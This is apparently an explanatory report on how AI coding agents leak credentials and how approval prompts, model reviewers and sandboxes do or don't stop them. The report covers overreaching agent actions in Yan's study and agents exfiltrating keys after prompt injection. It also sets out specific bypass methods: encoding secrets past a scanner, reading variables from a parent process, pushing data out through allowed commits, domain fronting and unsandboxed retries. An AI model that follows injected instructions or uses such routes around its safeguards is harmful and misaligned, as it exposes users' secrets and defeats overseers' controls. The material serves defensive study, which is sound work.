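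Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes attacks on three products. In one, Guan put instructions in the title of a pull request, and Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review ran commands that revealed two credentials, then reported them as "findings" in a public comment. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own key in a comment after a similar attack, and Google paid a bounty of $1,337.

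Guan got past all three of the GitHub Copilot agent's defences. The attack began with an instruction in a part of a bug report that GitHub doesn't display but the agent could read.

- GitHub removed sensitive environment variables from the shell that the agent used. The program that had started the shell still held them, and the agent could read them from there.
- A scanner looked for secrets in what the agent wrote. The agent encoded them first, and the scanner didn't recognise the result.
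- A firewall limited network connections. The agent sent the secrets out in an ordinary commit to GitHub, which the firewall had to permit.

Four credentials became public in this way. GitHub at first called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid $500. In March it published plans for the service that include tighter control of outgoing connections and credentials that are valid only for particular uses. Tighter control of connections wouldn't stop a secret from leaking through a commit, since the agent has to send commits to GitHub to do its job. A sandbox has the same problem with destinations that are on its allowlist because the work requires them.

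### Safe steps that combine

In the Copilot case, reading a variable and pushing a commit were both normal actions for the agent. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee, spent several months looking for leaks like this in the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own projects. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reported his findings in July 2026.

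Meged points out that a read-only command is not read-only in effect if its output goes to a public channel. In a typical attack, a stranger files a bug report containing shell commands, and the agent proposes to run them to investigate. The harness approves them because they only read information. The agent then posts the output in the discussion under the report, which makes any key in the output public. The harness approves this step too, because posting results is the agent's job.

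The harness checked every step, first whether the command could do damage and then whether the agent was allowed to comment. Both results were correct, but neither check covered where the text in the comment had come from. A rule applied to one call at a time can't enforce "post anything except what came from that command", because this depends on an earlier call.

Meged reported several such routes to Anthropic, which paid a bounty for each and closed it. He says he learned from each patch where the new boundary was and where to look next. In the last round, he recovered secrets without connecting to a server of his own, writing anything or leaving a trace in the logs. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, identifies the channel as download counters, the one used in the Hugging Face flaw.

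The other two products had related problems. In Google's Gemini CLI, the harness ran the command without enforcing a restriction the operator had configured, and the resulting security notice has the maximum severity of 10.0. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a job could write files that a later stage trusted. Accounts differ on how much Meged obtained. Help Net Security mentions stolen secrets only for Anthropic's pipeline, while Witts says Meged stole them from the vendors' own projects in general. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) adds that all three companies have released mitigations.

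Novee sells automated security testing and gains from making such flaws sound serious. The bounties and published security notices are better evidence than the firm's own description, and they support its main claim. The argument that closing one route at a time can't work is harder to assess. Meged thinks harnesses should check the data again at the moment of use, instead of relying on an earlier decision that a command or site was safe. That would catch a key on its way into a public comment, but would help less with download counters, where no single fetch contains anything to find.

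Both Meged and Guan attacked automated pipelines, in which nobody approves each step. In one of Guan's attacks, a person assigned the bug report to the agent, which then worked alone. Their success rates can't be applied to a developer at a terminal, who might refuse to post a comment containing a key. But the developer might also miss the leak, because the command and the comment would appear in separate prompts, possibly many minutes apart, and the published text could be encoded, as it was in the Copilot attack.

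## Can a supervisor notice the leak before approving it?

A supervisor can stop a leak if the approval prompt shows something suspicious and they read it closely enough, as the developer in the opening example could have done. But many people don't read every word, and many other leaks would look ordinary even to someone who did.

### What the prompt displays

The approval prompt typically shows the text of a shell command, or the name and arguments of any other tool. A supervisor can check these for an unfamiliar website or a readable password, but the text of a command may reveal little about what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. One example is a prompt to run a Python setup script. It looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

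In June 2026, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), a security research group, demonstrated an attack using a code repository that contained no malicious code. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports that the repository's setup instructions led the agent to run an initialization command, which fetched further instructions from a source the attacker controlled and ran them. This gave the attacker a working command line on the developer's machine, with access to any key the developer could read.

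A supervisor would have seen only an ordinary setup command. Reading the repository first would not have revealed the harmful part, which arrived during the run, but a careful reader might have noticed a script that downloaded text and ran it. 0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute. That is difficult here because the harness would have to pause the script midway, and an attacker could send harmless text to anyone who checked in advance.

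The approval prompt also leaves out where a value came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Because of an injected note, the agent fills a file called report.csv with every line of the invoices instead of the totals, and later requests approval to send the auditor that file. The user has approved the recipient, and the tool and file name look normal. The user could recognise the problem only by remembering how the agent had made the file several steps earlier.

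Encoding hides a secret from a supervisor even when the approval prompt displays every character, because an encoded key looks much like the session codes and file identifiers in ordinary web addresses. In the Hugging Face flaw, the addresses would have contained nothing to decode.

Sometimes the harness runs code before the user has agreed to anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that allowed this. In the simplest case, a developer opened a project whose settings file contained a command, and Claude Code ran it before prompting the developer to confirm that they trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the harness wait for the user's response.

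### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. It said that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks of launch.

Most requests are harmless and an attentive user should approve most of them, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Suppose 1,000 requests include five that would leak a secret. One user refuses all five and 65 harmless requests that they dislike for other reasons. Another user refuses 70 harmless requests and approves all five leaks. Both users approve 93% of requests. To measure attention, researchers need to know how many of the harmful requests people refuse, but usage data doesn't normally label which requests are harmful.

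Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. This seems a sensible way to supervise code, since a developer can undo a bad edit. It works less well for secrets, because a web request can send a key in a fraction of a second and interrupting the agent afterwards doesn't undo the leak.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Most (64%) often did so for at least one type. The share who often approved without close review was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, external services or connected tools (36%). Developers were therefore least careful with the type of action that would send a secret off the machine. Their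 greater care over reading secrets helps only when the harness requires approval, and agents open most project files without it.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than the rest to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%, a gap that could be chance). Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This second difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They needed to adjust for use because heavier users might both hear about more problems and tire of seeing more prompts.

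Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

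Almost all of Salerno and colleagues' respondents (98.1%) were more willing to approve read-only access. Favoring read-only access is a reasonable way to prevent damage to files but a poor way to prevent leaks, because web fetches and DNS lookups are read-only too. Most respondents (82.2%) were also more likely to approve requests from an agent in an isolated environment, so a sandbox may reduce the attention that people give to the prompts that remain.

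### What happens when researchers plant harmful requests

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four prompt designs, with 20 people per design.

| What the prompt displayed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
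| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the steps add up to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information helped reviewers considerably. In the invoice example, the last design added a statement to the log that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the next step would send it to the auditor. The benefit of this addition is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When a request's harm depended on several intermediate steps, people approved 7 of 30 with or without the statement.

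The more informative designs also took about twice as long as the basic one, which matters to a developer who sees dozens of prompts a day. They depend on software that can work out the history correctly. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this, and it flagged 107 of 120 planted violations. It missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six.

In ordinary work, far fewer than half of requests are harmful, and people who don't expect harmful requests are likely to miss more of them. But the volunteers were judging invented tasks, and a developer might spot something wrong in a project they know well. The 55% figure shows that a conventional prompt can fail often even when people are looking for harmful requests, but it is not an estimate of how many leaks a working developer would approve.

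In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 unsuspecting participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or handling email, with an agent they had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Li and colleagues attribute this to experts trusting the agent's process and paying less attention to its content.

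The 8.6% isn't directly comparable with the results from Hossain and colleagues, because noticing that an agent is deceptive is a different task from refusing a particular request. But it may better reflect a developer's usual state of mind. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, and that effective warnings interrupted the work and were quick to check.

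An assistant can make a harmful request even when no attacker is involved. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. About a third of these people let the assistant read private messages, and the same share let it read recent bank transactions, although the task required neither.

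A second group in Yan's study received prompts only for actions that a model had flagged as needing a decision. The model flagged all seven excessive actions, but people still approved 46% of them. Some approvals may have been deliberate, since most people allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which they might have found helpful. Still, detecting every doubtful action doesn't solve the problem if people then approve nearly half of them.

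People are also poor judges of whether they have checked enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 programmers did tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the basic tests. The programmers found and fixed the fault in 28% of these tasks in the first round and, after seeing their results, in 51% in the second. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The experiment concerned code, not approvals, but a leak gives just as little sign of failure, because the fetch succeeds and the agent carries on.

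Supervision works better when the problem is visible. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people supervising agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, but it also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load, partly because they had to follow the agent's written plan and its actions on the page at the same time.

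### When the instruction came from the user

A supervisor normally judges a request by comparing it with what they asked the agent to do. This comparison fails if an attacker wrote the instructions and the user passed them on. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The employee had pasted in a prompt from a colleague's email that told Claude to read the credentials, encode them and send them out, so each tool call matched the instructions.

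Claude complied 24 out of 25 times, but that doesn't measure how often a person would approve the steps. A request to open the cloud credentials file might still alarm an employee who pasted the prompt without reading it. But if he assumes his colleague had a reason for each step, he will probably approve that one too. Reminding him of his original instructions, as the better prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did, would only confirm that the agent was following them.

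A model reviewing the calls has the same difficulty. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same, and concludes that only limits on file and network access work in this situation.

### Remembered approvals

A user who is tired of prompts can set the harness to stop showing them. The saved permission rules described earlier can store secrets, and they also apply one decision to later calls that the user never sees.

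How much a saved rule covers depends on how the harness writes it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes Codex rules that allow every command starting with certain words. If a user allows the name of a network tool, the rule covers every later use of it, so the user no longer checks what follows the name, which is where a leaked secret usually appears. A rule that saves the exact command is narrower, but what that command does can still change. For example, a developer who permanently approves the command that runs the project's tests also approves tests that the agent will write later.

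Anthropic warns that the operator of a remote MCP server can also change the server's behaviour at any time after the user has approved it.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people about their habits before testing a new permission system, ConLeash. Thirteen used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. In the ordinary interface, this option approved the entire tool without limits. ConLeash confined each saved approval to a specific boundary. People chose "Always Allow" more often with ConLeash, but each choice permitted less, and 15 of the 16 preferred it. The sample is small, but the result suggests that harness designers can make saved approvals safer without asking users to read more.

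Salerno and colleagues argue that a harness shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence of a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Yan's experiment shows that people are also reluctant to set lasting rules. A third group of 35 participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action individually.

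It isn't clear why having rules made people more permissive, but they may have felt that the rules were already protecting them. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison. The few firm rules worked as intended. "Never" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they covered, while "allow" rules let 15 through without a prompt. For secrets, a saved refusal is much safer than a saved approval, because a mistaken approval can expose the key, while a mistaken refusal is only inconvenient.

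### Models as reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a model as a reviewer, because a model doesn't get tired after a hundred requests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes Claude Code's version, auto mode, as a set of built-in rules followed by a two-stage classifier that uses the session transcript. A reviewer with the transcript can connect a request to earlier steps that a person looking at a single prompt may miss.

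Anthropic says auto mode stops about 83% of overeager actions, where the agent does more than the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If 10 out of 10,000 commands were overeager, it would stop about eight, miss two, and block about 40 harmless commands. Most of its blocks would be mistakes, but about 48 interruptions is far fewer than the 10,000 a person would face if they had to approve every command.

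The 83% figure covers all kinds of overeager behaviour, so it isn't a detection rate for leaks. The newer Trajectory Labs test doesn't replace that figure, because it measured resistance to injection, which is a different risk. Neither figure covers instructions that the user pasted in.

In auto mode, the classifier doesn't review file operations that Claude Code already allows inside the working folder. An agent can therefore read a project's .env file without review, and the classifier can intervene only when the agent tries to do something with the contents.

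Codex's automatic review is narrower. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says it replaces the person only for actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox, making a blocked network request or using a connected tool that has side effects. Users have to switch the review on. The reviewing model checks for exfiltration, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. It blocks anything it rates as a critical risk and allows high-risk actions only if the user has sufficiently authorised them. If the review crashes or times out, the action doesn't run.

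With Codex's default settings, commands have no network access, so an attempt to send a secret out by a shell command has to go through review. If the user turns on network access, Codex treats requests that the network settings permit as activity inside the sandbox and runs them without a further check. Connected tools leave another gap, because Codex decides whether to ask for approval partly from the side effects declared in a tool's description, and the author of a malicious tool could leave them out.

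Users can find it hard to tell what these reviewers have let through. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in transparency and user control, particularly between the proposals and the commercial products. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. Codex depends on its sandbox more directly, because its reviewer never sees the actions that the sandbox permits.

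## What does a lightweight sandbox block, and what does it leave open?

A lightweight sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs, regardless of what the approval prompt displayed. In 0DIN's demonstration, the supervisor saw an ordinary setup command, and the harmful part arrived after the command had started. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why a harness can't prevent this alone. The harness can inspect a tool call before it runs, but it can't monitor or control any program the command then starts. The operating system can, because every program depends on it to open files and network connections.

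### How the operating system enforces the limits

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a small program that starts another program with its own view of the computer's files. Bubblewrap builds this view from a list of folders, each marked writable or read-only. If a folder isn't on the list, a command that tries to open it gets an error that the folder doesn't exist.

Bubblewrap can also put the command in its own network namespace, a private set of network connections separate from the computer's real ones. In Claude Code's sandbox, the namespace has no direct route to the outside, so the command can only connect through a filtering proxy, a program that runs on the same computer outside the sandbox and makes connections for it. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the command and the proxy communicate through a Unix socket, a channel between programs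 on one machine that appears as a file.

On macOS the sandbox uses Seatbelt, a framework that comes with the operating system. Seatbelt checks each operation against a profile, a list of rules about files and connections. A forbidden operation fails with a message that it isn't permitted. By default the profile blocks every network connection except the one to the proxy.

Linux also has seccomp, which filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system. Codex uses it by default alongside bubblewrap. In Claude Code, it is optional and stops commands from opening Unix sockets. Some powerful programs accept instructions through these sockets, including Docker, which runs containers. Anthropic warns that a command with access to Docker's socket effectively has access to the whole machine, because Docker runs outside the sandbox.

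### One web request, step by step

Suppose the agent in the opening example had fetched the page with a shell command, inside Claude Code's sandbox and in Manual mode. The request would have gone through these steps:

1. The harness starts the command in the sandbox and sets environment variables that give the proxy's location.
2. The download program reads those variables and asks the proxy for a connection to the site. A program that ignores the variables fails, because it has no other way out.
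3. The proxy compares the hostname, the part of the address that names the site, with the user's lists of denied and allowed domains. It refuses a denied host. The allowed list starts empty, so for a new host the command waits while the harness asks the user.
4. If the user agrees, the proxy looks up the site's numerical address. It refuses a name that leads only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses.
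5. The proxy opens the connection and passes data in both directions. For a secure address, the command has already encrypted the rest of the request with TLS, the standard method for protecting web traffic.

The key is in the encrypted part of the request, so the proxy can't read it and the prompt in step 3 can show only the site's name. Under regular permissions, the developer would also have seen the full command in an earlier prompt, but with auto-allow they would have had only the name to judge by, and in the example it looked reasonable.

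Claude Code's sandbox closes the DNS leak described earlier, at least for shell commands. DNS lookups normally use a type of traffic called UDP, which can't leave the sandbox, and the proxy looks up a domain name only after it passes the allowlist. A key encoded in an invented domain name therefore wouldn't reach the attacker's server unless somebody had approved that domain.

In auto mode, the third step instead has the model list the extra hosts it needs with each command, and the classifier reviews the hosts and the command together. Approval opens those hosts for that command only, whereas a person who answers "Yes" to a network prompt opens the host for the rest of the session. Auto mode therefore gives narrower access, but usually without asking the user about the destination.

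### What Claude Code and Codex cover by default

The products have similar sandboxes but different starting points. The table combines Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 with OpenAI's from June and July.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No, the user has to turn it on | Yes |
| What can commands read? | Almost the whole computer | Almost the whole computer |
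| Where can commands write? | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders |
| What network access do commands have? | None at first; each new host needs approval | None; Codex asks before running a command that needs it |
| What does the sandbox cover? | Shell commands and the programs they start | Shell commands, the programs they start and Codex's own file operations |
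| What runs outside it? | File tools, web fetching and search, MCP servers, hooks | Connectors, MCP servers, browser control, web search |

Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as when a session starts. OpenAI's newest description of the Codex default is a September 2026 copy of *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page. Under that default, Codex still works freely inside the project folder and asks before it uses the internet.

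According to Claude Code's current documentation, sandboxed commands can write only in certain folders, but by default they can read nearly everything, including files that contain credentials. This is looser than what Anthropic described when it launched the sandbox in October 2025, when it said that file isolation "ensures that Claude can only access or modify specific directories". Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so the user has to name them or turn on a setting that blocks reading from the home folder. Environment variables also pass into the sandbox unless the user lists them for removal.

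These defaults matter in a case like Anthropic's February 2026 exercise with the pasted prompt, where only file and network limits could have stopped the theft. By default, the sandbox provides only the network limit. A sandboxed command could read the credentials file, but sending the contents to a new host would bring up a network prompt, so the outcome would again depend on whether the employee approved the request.

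Codex users can restrict reading too. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system of profiles, still in beta. One profile blocks reading outside the project, except for the files that common tools need. Another blocks reading any file whose name ends in .env. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to find these files before the sandbox starts, and the user sets how many folders deep it searches. OpenAI's example uses three, so a .env file deeper than that could stay readable.

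If a user turns on network access in Codex's settings without also turning on the filtering proxy, commands can connect to any site. OpenAI doesn't allow its own staff this unrestricted access. It uses a managed list that permits expected destinations, blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains (OpenAI, 2026).

The products also differ in what they do when sandboxing isn't available. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has set it to stop. It has no sandbox on native Windows. Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen limits. Refusing is the better default for protecting secrets, because a developer who believes the sandbox is on may approve requests they would otherwise question.

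### When the secret is already in the context

When only shell commands are sandboxed, the harness keeps the model's context outside the sandbox. Once the model has read a key, it can put the key in an argument to any of its tools, several of which also run outside the sandbox.

In Claude Code, the list of allowed domains restricts sandboxed commands but not the web-fetching tool. The sandbox setting that blocks reading a file also doesn't apply to the harness's file-reading tool. An agent could therefore read a key from a settings file with one tool and send it to a website with the other, without running a shell command. The sandbox would have made no difference in the original version of the opening example, because the agent used its web-fetching tool.

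Permission rules apply to both tools, but in the Hugging Face flaw they allowed the fetch without a prompt. A sandbox wouldn't have blocked the fetch, because it didn't come from a shell command.

Users can reduce this problem with a permission rule that denies reading a particular file. The rule applies to the file-reading tool, and Claude Code also adds it to the sandbox's limits. When the sandbox is on, the operating system blocks any shell command from opening the file, which largely answers jankovd's complaint that a user would have to list every command able to display it.

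The link between the two systems can also widen access. If a user answers a network prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the answer as a permission rule for web fetching. A developer who approves a host this way to finish an installation also lets the web-fetching tool use that host without asking. The sandbox reads the same rules, so shell commands can also reach a site approved for looking up documentation.

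A sandbox around shell commands also doesn't cover MCP servers. Local servers run with the user's full access, and remote ones run on somebody else's computer. A malicious tool like those Jia and colleagues tested would receive the conversation as an argument, and the sandbox would not restrict what the tool did next.

By default, Codex answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI presents this as protection against prompt injection, but it should also make leaks harder, because the owner of a page receives no request when the agent looks it up. OpenAI still receives the search query. Users lose this protection if they turn on live browsing or run Codex with full access, which turns it on by default.

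A more complete fix is to sandbox the harness itself. Anthropic suggests running Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, the separately published software that the built-in sandbox uses. The same limits then apply to the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. However, the harness still has to connect to the model's provider, and limits on the user's machine don't apply to requests from tools that run on the provider's servers.

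### Commands that leave the sandbox

Some programs, such as Docker and most database clients, don't work inside a sandbox. The database clients fail because they ignore the proxy, which is their only route to the network. When the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code reports the host to the model, and the model may then send a request to rerun the command without the sandbox. Anthropic calls this option an escape hatch, and it is available by default.

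Who approves the retry depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". In auto mode, a classifier decides. If the user has switched off all permission prompts, the retry runs automatically.

A saved approval can also remove the check. Suppose a developer has a rule that allows every use of a certain download program. The sandbox blocks one of the program's requests because the host is unfamiliar, and the model tries to rerun the command outside the sandbox. The rule also covers the retry, so the command runs without a prompt and can connect to any host. The developer may have written the rule before turning on the sandbox, without meaning to exempt anything from it.

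In this design, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the limits. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without them. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, avoided this by running the whole agent loop in a virtual machine, so nothing outside could exempt a command from the limits. Anthropic later moved the loop out because the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The code that the agent runs stayed inside the machine.

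Claude Code users can turn off the retry with a setting called strict sandbox mode, but they may then need to list programs that always run outside the sandbox. If a listed program acts on a file in the project, the agent can write that file and then have the program act on it with the user's full access. Anthropic therefore advises users to keep the list narrow and to allow one more host or folder instead where that would be enough.

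Codex allows similar exemptions. The rules described earlier, which match a command's first words, can also let the command run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's internal rules let agents view the logs of programs running on its servers this way without approval. Viewing logs is convenient for debugging and can't change anything, but it can still put a secret from a log into the agent's context.

### McCanna's bubblewrap configuration

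McCanna dropped his advice to run the agent under a separate user account, described earlier, after about a week. *A better way to limit Claude Code (and other coding agents!) access* explains that adjusting file permissions for the second account was tedious and that the account did not limit network access. In January 2026 he published a bubblewrap configuration instead, which runs all of Claude Code inside the sandbox with approval prompts switched off. He prefers his own wrapper to Anthropic's because a bug in Claude Code could leave the built-in limits inactive, and because his wrapper also works with other agents.

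The configuration gives the agent the project folder, the system's programs and a few items from the home folder. It also places an empty file over each of three named .env files, so that a program opening one finds nothing in it. Its effect on a secret depends on where the secret is:

| Location of the secret | Can the agent read it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SSH keys and cloud credentials in the home folder | No | The sandbox doesn't contain those folders |
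| .env, .env.local and .env.production in the project's top folder | No | An empty file covers each one |
| A .env file with another name or in a subfolder | Yes | The configuration covers only the files it names |
| Permission rules saved in the project | Yes | The agent has the rest of the project folder |
| Environment variables | Yes | The configuration doesn't clear them |
| Claude Code's login token | Yes | The sandbox includes the folder that holds it |

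The agent can send out anything it can read. The configuration shares the computer's network connection with the sandbox and has no filtering proxy, and since the prompts are off, nobody reviews where the data goes. The configuration would protect a cloud password in the home folder from theft, but not a token in a test file in the project.

McCanna runs the harness inside bubblewrap, so neither its file-reading tool nor a shell command can open the SSH keys. In this respect, his file limits are stronger than the defaults of Claude Code's sandbox, which let a command read the keys and rely on blocking the connection afterwards. McCanna credits both approaches with stopping an agent from stealing the keys.

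The login folder is the weakest part of the file limits. McCanna includes it so that he doesn't have to log in at every start, and he makes it writable. The agent can read the user's Claude account token there and change settings that Claude Code will load in a later session, perhaps one without the wrapper. Anthropic's sandbox stops commands from writing to most of that folder, because a command could edit those settings to give itself more access.

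In a follow-up, *A detailed writeup of Claude Code constrained by Bubblewrap*, McCanna calls network access the hardest choice. He left it on because most programming requires downloads, and he says the sandbox doesn't prevent exfiltration over the network. Blocking it would mean fetching every dependency in advance and working offline.

The longer script in the follow-up also leaves out the three empty files. Anyone who copies it gets a more flexible sandbox but again exposes the project's .env file, the file McCanna had set out to protect. The six tests he publishes with the script check that the home folder, the temporary files and the SSH keys are hidden, but none of them checks .env.

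The configuration protects well against an agent that accidentally deletes the wrong folder or reads private documents. For secrets inside the project, Claude Code's built-in sandbox is probably safer when a person answers its network prompts. A developer could combine the two by cutting off bubblewrap's network and adding a filtering proxy, but such a proxy is difficult to get right, as Anthropic found with its own.

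### An allowlist grants capabilities

Claude Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, a stronger boundary than a lightweight sandbox, but it controlled network access similarly, with a proxy and a list of permitted hosts. The list had to include api.anthropic.com because the product can't work without Anthropic's service.

An outside researcher reported how an attacker could use this. The attack began with a file in the user's work folder that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. (An API is the interface through which programs use a service, and the key determines whose account they use.) Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account in Anthropic's file storage. The proxy let the requests through because Anthropic was a permitted destination.

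Every part of the sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic says its mistake was to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a host allows everything a program can do there. Allowing api.anthropic.com had allowed uploads to any account on the service.

Anthropic fixed the problem with another proxy, which intercepts and reads requests to its API. This proxy accepts only requests that carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks certain headers (extra fields in a request) that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because uploads from Cowork reach its servers looking the same as uploads from any other customer's program.

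The same reasoning applies to ordinary allowlists. A developer who allows github.com so that the agent can download code also lets it post comments and push commits, including to an attacker's account if the agent has a credential for it. The Copilot attack described earlier sent the secrets out in a commit to GitHub. OpenAI's internal allowlist contains every subdomain of openai.com, and what the agent can send to them depends on what data those services accept and whose keys they accept. Before adding a host, a developer should ask whether a stranger could receive data through it. A site that only serves documentation is a much smaller risk than one where anybody can open an account.

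Anthropic notes that the well-established parts of its sandboxes have been dependable, but the allowlist proxy it built itself failed. Other sandbox software has had bugs too, so a sandbox limit can fail until the vendor finds and fixes the bug.

### What a hostname check can't see

The Cowork fix works because the new proxy can read the requests. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox normally can't, because it forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it. It can detect that a command is connecting to github.com, but not whether the command is downloading a library or publishing a key, so it couldn't apply a rule like Cowork's.

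The hostname that the proxy checks may also be misleading, because the command supplies it. Many unrelated sites share the same servers at large hosting companies, so a program can give a permitted name when it opens the connection and name a different site inside the encrypted request. This technique is called domain fronting. If the hosting company doesn't reject the mismatch, the data goes to a site that isn't on the permitted list. Anthropic acknowledges that code in its sandbox could do this.

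OpenAI describes a related weakness in Codex's filtering proxy. The proxy checks a hostname's address before connecting, to stop outside hostnames from pointing to private machines on the user's network. An attacker who controls the hostname can change its address between the check and the connection, and OpenAI says its check reduces this risk without eliminating it. This mainly endangers services on the local network, which may hold data the agent couldn't otherwise reach.

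Users who need more can install a proxy that decrypts traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. The sandboxed programs have to be set up to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy has access to everything that passes through it, including passwords. Claude Code's own proxy has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic for credential substitution, but the setting doesn't filter content.

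Both weaknesses matter mostly in a deliberate attack. A model that puts a key in a web address by mistake won't disguise the destination, so a hostname check with a short allowlist should stop most accidental leaks to unfamiliar sites. The check won't stop an accident like Claude's attempt to publish an internal report if the code-sharing site is on the allowlist.

### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

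The security team at NVIDIA that tests AI systems by attacking them has published a list of controls for coding agents. It considers three of them mandatory:

- Block network access to arbitrary sites. Connections should need a person's approval or a place on a narrow allowlist, and the team also recommends limiting DNS lookups to trusted servers.
- Block writing outside the project folder, since a changed startup file or a planted program can run later with the user's full access.
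- Block changes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are. These files can define hooks and MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox.

With the sandbox on, Claude Code's shell commands meet the first two requirements, though a broad allowlist or an exempt program can undo either. Both products protect their main configuration files from sandboxed commands, which meets much of the third. But NVIDIA says that only the user should be able to edit such files, by hand, and that the program shouldn't even give the user the option to approve an agent's edit. McCanna's configuration meets only the second requirement, and only partly, because the login folder is writable.

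The further controls that NVIDIA recommends but doesn't require include blocking reads outside the project, sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts, using a virtual machine to separate the agent from the user's operating system kernel, and supplying secrets without showing them to the agent. It also advises clearing out sandboxes regularly so that secrets and code don't build up in them.

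NVIDIA also recommends that a person approve every exception to the sandbox's limits, and says that approving once and allowing many later uses isn't adequate. Claude Code and Codex both let a user approve something for a whole session. Auto mode comes closer to NVIDIA's advice because it grants exceptions to single commands, although a classifier makes the decision instead of a person. Following the advice strictly would bring back many of the prompts that people stop reading, which may be why NVIDIA also recommends narrow allowlists for routine connections and bans that no user can override.

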